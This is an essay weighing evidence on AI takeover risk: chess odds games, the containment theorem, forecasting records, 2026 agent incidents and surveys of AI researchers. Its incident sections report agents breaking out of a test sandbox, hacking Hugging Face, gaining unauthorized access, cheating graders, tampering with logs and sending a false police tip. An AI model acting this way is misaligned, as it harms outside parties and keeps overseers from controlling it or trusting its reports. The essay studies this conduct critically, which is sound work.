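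Some people hope that humanity could keep control from a more intelligent AI because people already control the factories, the power stations and the armies. Chess offers a rough test of whether a head start can outweigh intelligence, since a strong player can give a weaker one extra pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports an amateur's games against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. titotal finds that the amateur can win with enough extra material, so intelligence doesn't overcome every disadvantage.

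But people have misjudged how much is enough. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that losing its queen would cut the chess rating of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, from about 3,500 to about 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should then beat it reliably. The essay counts each pawn as 200 rating points. A knight is worth about three pawns, so the grandmaster should be able to give one up and still be 400 points ahead, a lead that normally produces a score of about 91%.

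Programmers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, to play at a material disadvantage. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that one version beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14 to 2 in fast games, despite starting each game a knight down. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), very strong grandmasters can beat the engine in fast games when it gives up its queen for a knight, but average grandmasters can't.

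Slower games give people more time to use their advantage. In November 2025, 19 strong players met in Jerusalem for long games in which the engine mostly started a rook down. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that a master is no longer guaranteed to win under these conditions, which almost everyone would have taken for granted for decades.

Smarter agents are hard to predict, which weakens one argument on each side. A sceptic who can't think of a way for AI to win has learned little about whether one exists, because a weaker player usually can't see how a stronger one will win. But someone who expects a takeover can't just say that a superintelligence would find a way. That claim assumes that the system would seek power and that its intelligence would outweigh humanity's head start, and both assumptions need separate evidence.

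### The theorem about checking programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that when we can't foresee what an AI will do, no inspection by another program can be guaranteed to show whether it is safe.

They start from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Turing showed that no program can correctly predict which will happen for every program and input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite, running forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stopping if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call this the halting problem.

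Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm could examine any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* without any contact with the outside world. If *T* stops, HaltHarm then does something that definitely harms people.
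3. HaltHarm is harmful if *T* stops and harmless if *T* runs forever. So Harm's verdict on HaltHarm also reveals whether *T* stops.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm can't exist.

The argument applies the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program. Guaranteeing its safety would then require a guarantee about every program it might run.

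The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must work on every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, compares it to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, which doesn't stop anyone from proving Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, anyone can see what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Engineers have also proved that an entire operating system meets its specification. CSER adds that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

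Alfonseca and colleagues used "busy beavers" to show how hard the problem is, but the example has since come to support CSER. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible, for its number of internal states, before it stops. In 2021, mathematicians had identified busy beavers only for up to four states. About 40 five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody could prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed that a program discovered in 1989 was the five-state busy beaver. The five-state case is now completely solved, even though there is still no method that works for every size.

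The theorem rules out a program that always answers and is always right, but not one that approves only what it can prove safe and rejects everything else. This cautious checker would never approve a dangerous system, though it would also reject many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people manage without perfect checks, since billions of programs run on phones and computers with no proof of safety. They doubt that this confidence should extend to superintelligence.

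That doubt is reasonable because a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote, it acts in a world nobody can fully describe, and nobody has a definition of harm precise enough for a proof. These reasons have little to do with the halting problem. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk. The theorem about the halting problem would be true whether or not AI was going to take control, so learning about it shouldn't change how likely anybody thinks a takeover is.

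### Warnings that change the outcome

A prediction about AI can change what companies and governments do and so become false, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on an eclipse.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they impose strict controls. If she announces 20%, the governments act, and the risk falls to 2%. If she announces 2%, they do nothing, and the risk rises to 20%. Neither number is right once the governments have heard it. She can avoid the problem by announcing both numbers with their conditions, which is also more useful to the governments. Hinton does something similar when he says that humanity will probably be fine if it does the right thing.

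A warning may look foolish after people heed it. In the 1990s, programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent years repairing their systems, and few serious failures followed. People still argue whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the warnings exaggerated the danger, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

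Warnings can also increase a risk. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that transformative AI is coming creates pressure to build it first. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model to describe another way this could happen. When people think humanity may soon end, they have a reason to enjoy what they have now and less reason to pay for a safer future. The risk of their own death has a weaker effect, because they can partly make up for it by having children who outlive them. These results come from a model, though, and several AI executives called for slower development during the public alarm of September 2026.

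Even without any feedback, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Sienicki and Sienicki note that humanity could go extinct after a low estimate or survive after a high one. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk this century at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and humanity survives. They gave survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, so surviving the whole century favours the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Extinction would favour the first by ten to one, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

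### The record of technology forecasts

People have often predicted technological advances much too early. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams expected the pace of progress to become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini explain that he started from the rate at which coal production doubled and later extended the same law to human thought.

Forecasters sometimes predict the right development but get the date wrong. *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess, describes how David Levy, a strong player, bet the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would beat him by 1978. Levy won the deciding match 4.5 to 1.5. Ten years later a computer beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former world championship candidate, so McCarthy and Newell had been about a decade too early.

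Others have predicted too little progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the abilities of chess computers in 1965 and lost to one in 1967. *How We’re Predicting AI* quotes a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the Boeing 247, a 1930s model that carried ten people.

People retell stories like these because the forecasts were so badly wrong, so the stories aren't a fair sample. *How We're Predicting AI* offers better evidence because it examined a collection of forecasts about when AI would arrive. Whenever they were made, the forecasts tended to put AI 15 to 25 years away. Because the predicted date kept moving later, the forecasts can't have rested on much knowledge of how far there was to go. No group of forecasters stood out, and the study concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on the timing of AI.

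Individual forecasters can have poor records too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews Yudkowsky's early writings and finds a series of dramatic, confident beliefs about where technology was heading. This is a reason not to take his estimates on trust. His argument about the drive to the airport doesn't depend on his record, because anyone can check it.

One reason for these failures is that we can't tell from a trend when it will end. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau. The early part of that curve looks almost identical to growth that never stops. The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but expects new ones to take over, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Sceptics expect a plateau. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society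 depends largely on such views of history, which expertise in computer science can't settle. They cite Hinton, who has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so their record is a reason to consider a wider range of dates, not to assume that powerful AI is far away. Another ten-year error like McCarthy and Newell's could ruin a forecast of extinction by 2030, such as Jacob Coxon's, but it would make much less difference to a forecast for 2100.

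### Which obstacles research could reduce

We cannot be certain about what will happen over the whole century. The outcome depends partly on decisions people haven't made yet, including some they will make in response to forecasts, and no amount of study will let us predict every move of an agent smarter than us. The halting problem implies only that no safety test can work on every possible program.

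No one can yet give a firm probability that AI will take control this century, mainly because there is so little to check one against. Experts disagree on the reference class, past forecasts of AI's arrival were poor, and surviving one century would be weak evidence of which estimates were good. Forecasters' warnings can also change the outcome. Forecasters can account for this by giving a separate probability for each policy, but people will only see the result of the policy they choose.

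Research could help most with our ignorance of the machines themselves. It could show what goals a training method tends to produce, whether a particular system accepts correction, and how large an advantage people would need over a more capable opponent. Tests on current models already provide evidence on some of these questions. Learning the answers would narrow the range of reasonable credences about the outcome, even if nobody could predict the individual steps leading to it.

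## What can be learned from the AI systems we have?

No AI system has tried to take control of humanity, so researchers cannot study an attempt. They can still test whether today's systems have the abilities a takeover would need, whether these systems break rules to get results, and how quickly people notice when they do. The findings apply to later systems to the extent that developers keep training them in similar ways.

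Much of the relevant evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It matters here because of Paul Christiano's argument that training agents to maximise reward could lead them to undermine human control. Reward hacking is far less serious than undermining human control, and most of the dispute is about whether it leads there.

### The Hugging Face incident

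In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

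Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, sometimes by tampering with logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages on the board.

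All this served a very small goal. OpenAI (2026) at first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. By August the company had found that most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, and kept going because they assumed the scoring program would also check how they got them. It didn't, so the extra hacking gained them nothing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

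The incident bears on Thorstad's point that an agent with a use for power might still not seek it. Some of the July agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which looks like a small case of instrumental convergence. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. So a model can recognise a limit without keeping to it. However, OpenAI had told these models to hack and had weakened their tendency to refuse, so this is much weaker evidence than the same behaviour from an agent asked to book a flight.

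People were slow to notice. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during a training run, and one OpenAI team saw some of the activity later that month. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The company then stopped the test runs and locked the main model away. This wasn't a loss of control in the strict sense, because people could switch the agents off as soon as they knew what was going on, but for more than a week nobody did.

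### What else the companies disclosed

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged a previously undisclosed episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The day before, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Since outsiders had to uncover this episode, the public list of incidents is probably incomplete.

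Anthropic reviewed its own records after the July incident and changed its mind about what it found. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The Decoder reports that Anthropic classed these cases as operational errors rather than alignment failures, because the models had reasonably taken the real systems for simulated ones.

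Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. This time Anthropic did fault the models, which tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company was most worried by a case in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public library of Python software.

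Some of the findings were reassuring. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In one of the original three cases, the model worked out that the system it had broken into had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped without being told to, which is the kind of restraint Thorstad hopes for.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, were milder. They took place on real websites, including some US government sites, and the company judged the real-world impact minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model submitted a real government form and another obtained data that normally costs money. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.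 Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, apparently while making up example content for a web form. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### How often models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December, measures how often agents cheat, which a list of incidents can't show. It runs them through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

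Gray Swan lists this test under loss of control. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports its reasoning that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how well low-stakes cheating predicts high-stakes behavior.

The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the lowest belongs to one of the most capable models in the world, so cheating isn't simply a by-product of ability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. But according to CyberScoop, the institute found that more capable models were no more prone to it, and its researchers suspect the methods used in training. If they are right, developers could reduce cheating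 by changing those methods.

A low rate of cheating is less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If 1,200 agents each had a 0.8% chance of cheating, we would expect about ten to cheat, and the chance that none would is roughly 1 in 15,000. In July the agents also passed on their discoveries, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes any good result weaker evidence of how they behave outside tests.

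### How far should an incident move anyone?

If an incident like the one in July had a 60% chance of happening in worlds where people later lose control of AI, and a 20% chance in worlds where they keep it, the likelihood ratio would be three.

Someone who began with a 5% credence in loss of control expects people to lose control in 50 of 1,000 possible worlds and keep it in the other 950. The incident happens in 30 of the 50 and in 190 of the 950. Once it has happened, she can rule out the worlds without it. Of the 220 that remain, 30 end in loss of control, so her credence should rise to about 14%.

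Someone who began at 0.1% expects loss of control in 10 out of 10,000 worlds. The incident happens in 6 of those and in 1,998 of the other 9,990, so his credence should rise to 6 in 2,004, or about 0.3%.

Both of them have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they still disagree widely. She now puts the risk at about one in seven, and he puts it at about one in 330. Evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't remove a difference in starting points. He would need four independent pieces of evidence this strong to get above 5%, and the same four would take her to about 81%.

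The incidents of 2026 shouldn't be counted as four independent pieces of evidence, because several arose from hacking tests with weakened safeguards and the models involved had probably learned in similar ways. Anyone who had already taken the July incident into account had reason to expect similar ones, so the autumn's disclosures should have changed that person's view less.

The ratio of three can also be disputed, because nobody can observe a sample of worlds and count how many have such accidents. An engineer might say that companies in a hurry are likely to have accidents like this whether or not they eventually lose control, and put the chances at 90% if they do and 80% if they don't. The ratio is then 1.125, and a credence of 5% rises only to 5.6%. One could even argue for a ratio below one. A public scare that does little damage may push companies to take more care, so such scares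 could be more common in worlds where people keep control. With a ratio of one half, 5% would fall to 2.6%.

Some of this disagreement arises because people describe the evidence differently. Some AI agent was almost certain to break some rule in 2026 whether or not AI will eventually take control, so that fact alone is almost no evidence either way. It was much less certain that 1,200 agents would cooperate for days to fool a scoring program, so people who expected this and people who didn't have more to argue about. Geoffrey Hinton has the second description in mind when he counts the incident as science fiction come true.

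### Early forms of takeover, or ordinary faults?

People who see the incidents as early forms of the feared behaviour point to how it developed in training. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Christiano's argument would lead us to expect this. The attempts to tamper with logs went further. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 earlier cases in which agents both overstepped their instructions and deceived someone, but none in which they effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. Routine checks could have caught all 25, but such checks rely on records that tampering could corrupt.

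On the other reading, these were engineering faults with known causes. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that may have had no solution and no acceptable way to give up. Anthropic connected its models to the internet by mistake. Reward hacking is also a familiar problem. OpenAI recalls an agent from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but instead kept circling to collect the same targets. Engineers can fix such faults once they find them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. METR's catalogue also gives this reading some support, since METR judges that the agents were far from able to keep themselves running against a determined effort to shut them down.

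The two readings lead to different expectations. If these are ordinary faults, cheating rates should fall at one developer after another, fixed faults should stay fixed, and people should catch new incidents earlier and at a smaller scale. Agents with an acceptable way to give up should mostly take it. If these are early forms of something worse, fixes should remove crude cheating but leave subtle cheating. Agents should get better at hiding what they do from people as well as from scoring programs, and serious incidents should start occurring in everyday work with the normal safeguards on.

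Another incident wouldn't settle much by itself, because both sides can expect more of them as companies run more agents and, as OpenAI predicts, as openly available models catch up. A fault that came back after a repair would be stronger evidence. That has arguably happened once. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped out the agents' first message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another. The engineers can reply that the repairs were for a different problem, because the people making them hadn't understood what the board was.

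The low rates for OpenAI's newest models support the engineers' reading so far. But the readings could be true together, because a takeover could also start from an ordinary fault that nobody found in time. Much then depends on whether people can find and fix faults faster than the systems become more capable.

### AI research is speeding up

From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff there for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.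 The estimate from benchmark scores alone is 1.9 times. METR attributes most of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly halt progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in its latest view. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence could be read in more than one way. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

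When AI speeds up AI research, companies have less time to fix faults in their models. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. At twice the old pace, models improve as much in seven months as they used to in 14, so a company may still be looking for a fault in one model when it is already running a much more capable one. The speed-up is almost no evidence about whether AI systems would resist control, since perfectly obedient ones would speed up research too.

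### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma", because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A law written in the spring of 2026 to stop single agents from copying themselves would have done nothing about hundreds of agents working together through a message board. Suppose instead that a government starts with a credence of 5% in loss of control and waits to act until its credence reaches 50%. It would need evidence 19 times as probable in worlds where people lose control as in worlds where they keep it. Perhaps only a serious takeover attempt would provide evidence that strong, and by then it might be too late to act.

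Bengio and colleagues published their report in February, before the July incident. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. They found no agreement among experts about later systems.

The year's evidence helps with only part of that disagreement, which concerns ability, behaviour and use. Since July, it has been harder to doubt AI's ability, at least in hacking and in cooperation between agents. The evidence on behaviour is mixed, because some agents were reckless but rates of cheating fell. There is little evidence about use, because most of these events took place in tests. People can still decide how much of the economy, the power supply or the armed forces to hand over to AI.

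One response to the dilemma is to agree in advance to act on a certain warning sign, even without proof of danger. Anthropic had set itself such a threshold for the acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August understated how much research was speeding up, which the public found out in November.

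## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

News reports often claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That number comes from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its best-known survey, in October 2023, the project wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in October 2025. The project has since released a smaller 2024 edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

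### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

In 2023, 1,321 of the participants estimated how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Using the same data, Kauk (2026) found in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

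That wide, lopsided spread explains the gap between the mean and the median. If nine researchers answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 70%, the median would be the middle answer, 5%. The mean would be about 16%, because a few answers are far above 5% and none can be far below it. If the highest answer rose from 70% to 99%, the mean would rise to about 19% and the median wouldn't change.

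A median of 5% means that half of the researchers gave 5% or more. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading it as meaning that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe. A reader who thought every researcher equally likely to be right would adopt the mean, 16%, as their own credence. Both figures correctly summarize the same answers, so someone can reassure or alarm people by choosing which one to quote.

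Both numbers cover extinction and disempowerment together. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace acknowledges that the answers don't show how the probability is split between the two, and that extinction's share may be low. The headlines about wiping out humanity omitted this.

### How the wording changed the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the question, all about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

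| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row gives a higher probability than the first, but they can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the wording had no effect, a gap in the means this large would arise less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 edition had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of mistake in 1983, when they found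 that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

Surprisingly, participants gave almost as high a probability for the next 100 years as for all of time. They may believe that nearly all the danger lies in those 100 years, or they may, like Geoffrey Hinton, have a number in mind that isn't tied to any period.

Nearly all the participants also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the worst outcome, the median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. These numbers are lower than one would expect, since the worst category is at least as broad as extinction and the assumption removes one reason for thinking the danger remote. Perhaps people gave lower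 numbers because they had to leave room for the good outcomes.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. The gap of almost 70 years is hard to explain, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

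The most extreme example of a framing effect comes from a different study, by Ezra Karger and colleagues. When they first gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the estimates of extinction risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million. People who answer "5%" may therefore just mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts replies that somebody whose real estimate was 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that the effect has appeared only once. That is a fair defence of what the researchers meant, but a weaker defence of the number's accuracy. Grace and colleagues themselves count the framing effects as evidence against accuracy.

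Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The question with five outcomes includes that assumption, but the three in the table do not. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Specifying this might not lower the estimates, though, since the only version that named a cause produced the highest ones.

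### Who answers

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, their mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% from 2023, because the leaders were considering every possible cause, not only AI, and a shorter period. The leaders also differed in what they meant by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment and thought it might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

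Even so, selection probably explains much of the difference. People who think AI could end humanity have more reason to make a career of preventing it than people who think the idea is silly. Selection can also produce much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question as the 2023 survey, before the event began.

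But worried researchers might also be right because they have studied the subject. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median of 9%, while those who had thought little about them gave 5%. The survey can't show whether thinking about the subject made the first group more worried or whether they thought about it because they were already worried.

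Selection may also have inflated the 5%. We know only that half of the 15% who responded gave at least that much, which is fewer than one in twelve of those contacted. Grace's *FAQ* offers several reasons to think non-respondents would have answered similarly. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. And the median was 5% even among participants who had hardly thought about the subject. This last reason is the strongest, because people who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to publicise it. Some of the bias may even have lowered the median, since researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond and gave a median of 10%.

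Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, raised an objection that is harder to answer. She told Scientific American that the six venues didn't include the main conferences on AI and ethics. There is no official list of AI experts, so whoever runs a survey has to decide who counts as one.

Critics also object that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on $50 payments to participants, which attract people with no particular interest in the topic. Spending about $100,000 on reducing bias would make little sense if the aim were to bias the results. This is a good answer to the suspicion that someone manipulated the results, but a team's interests can still influence which questions it thinks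 to ask.

### What researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers an open question: what one thing most worries you about AI? In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they think that asking for a probability of extinction was the wrong approach, because it treats researchers as people with special access to the future and hides how varied their concerns are.

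They sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Only 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% the alignment and control of AI, and 1.0% disempowerment. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). The team presented its findings in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

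AI researchers can worry most about other risks and still think extinction likely enough to guard against. Participants in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues held both views. When they were asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, the spread of false information came top, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. Yet the median participant gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. The London study is compatible with these results, and it is good evidence that extinction is seldom what AI researchers worry about most.

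The London study has more participants than any edition of the AI Impacts survey, but a large sample can still be unrepresentative. The team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. Researchers' choices also vary widely when they pick from a list of risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts each chose three main concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 risks. Only 26.8% of them chose the most popular option, weapons and cyberattacks.

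### Why they disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, on how far they agreed with nine statements. Their opinions tended to cluster into two views. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, and talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and might escape control.

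The opinions in each bundle were only loosely linked. 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but a journalist could quote someone who holds both in support of either side.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Of the experts, 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among experts familiar with it, 15% believed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

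This explanation is weaker than it looks. People who already fear a takeover have more reason to read about it, so the concern may have come before the knowledge. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also had only a weak correlation (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field gave each participant a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and opinions barely changed. A few pages can't convey a whole literature, but one would expect them to have some effect if ignorance were the main cause of the scepticism. The sample was also small and included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

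Alternatively, the two groups may disagree about what future machines will be like. Someone who expects a better version of today's software doesn't need a theory about its drives, and may know the theory well but think it irrelevant.

### How 241 models came to agree on 10%

People's estimates range from 0% to 70% and are not converging, but AI systems give similar answers. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'.

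Kauk concludes that the 241 answers are unlikely to be independent and probably reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the way companies train models to behave. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes news of what Hinton said and probably the results of the survey. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Their agreement is therefore probably less impressive than it would be among 241 independent estimates, whose average would have a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points.

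If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* estimates provide only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The 241 models would be equivalent to about two independent models at a correlation of 0.5, and to one at a correlation of 1, however many more Kauk added. Their agreement could come from a shared error, so it doesn't show that they are right.

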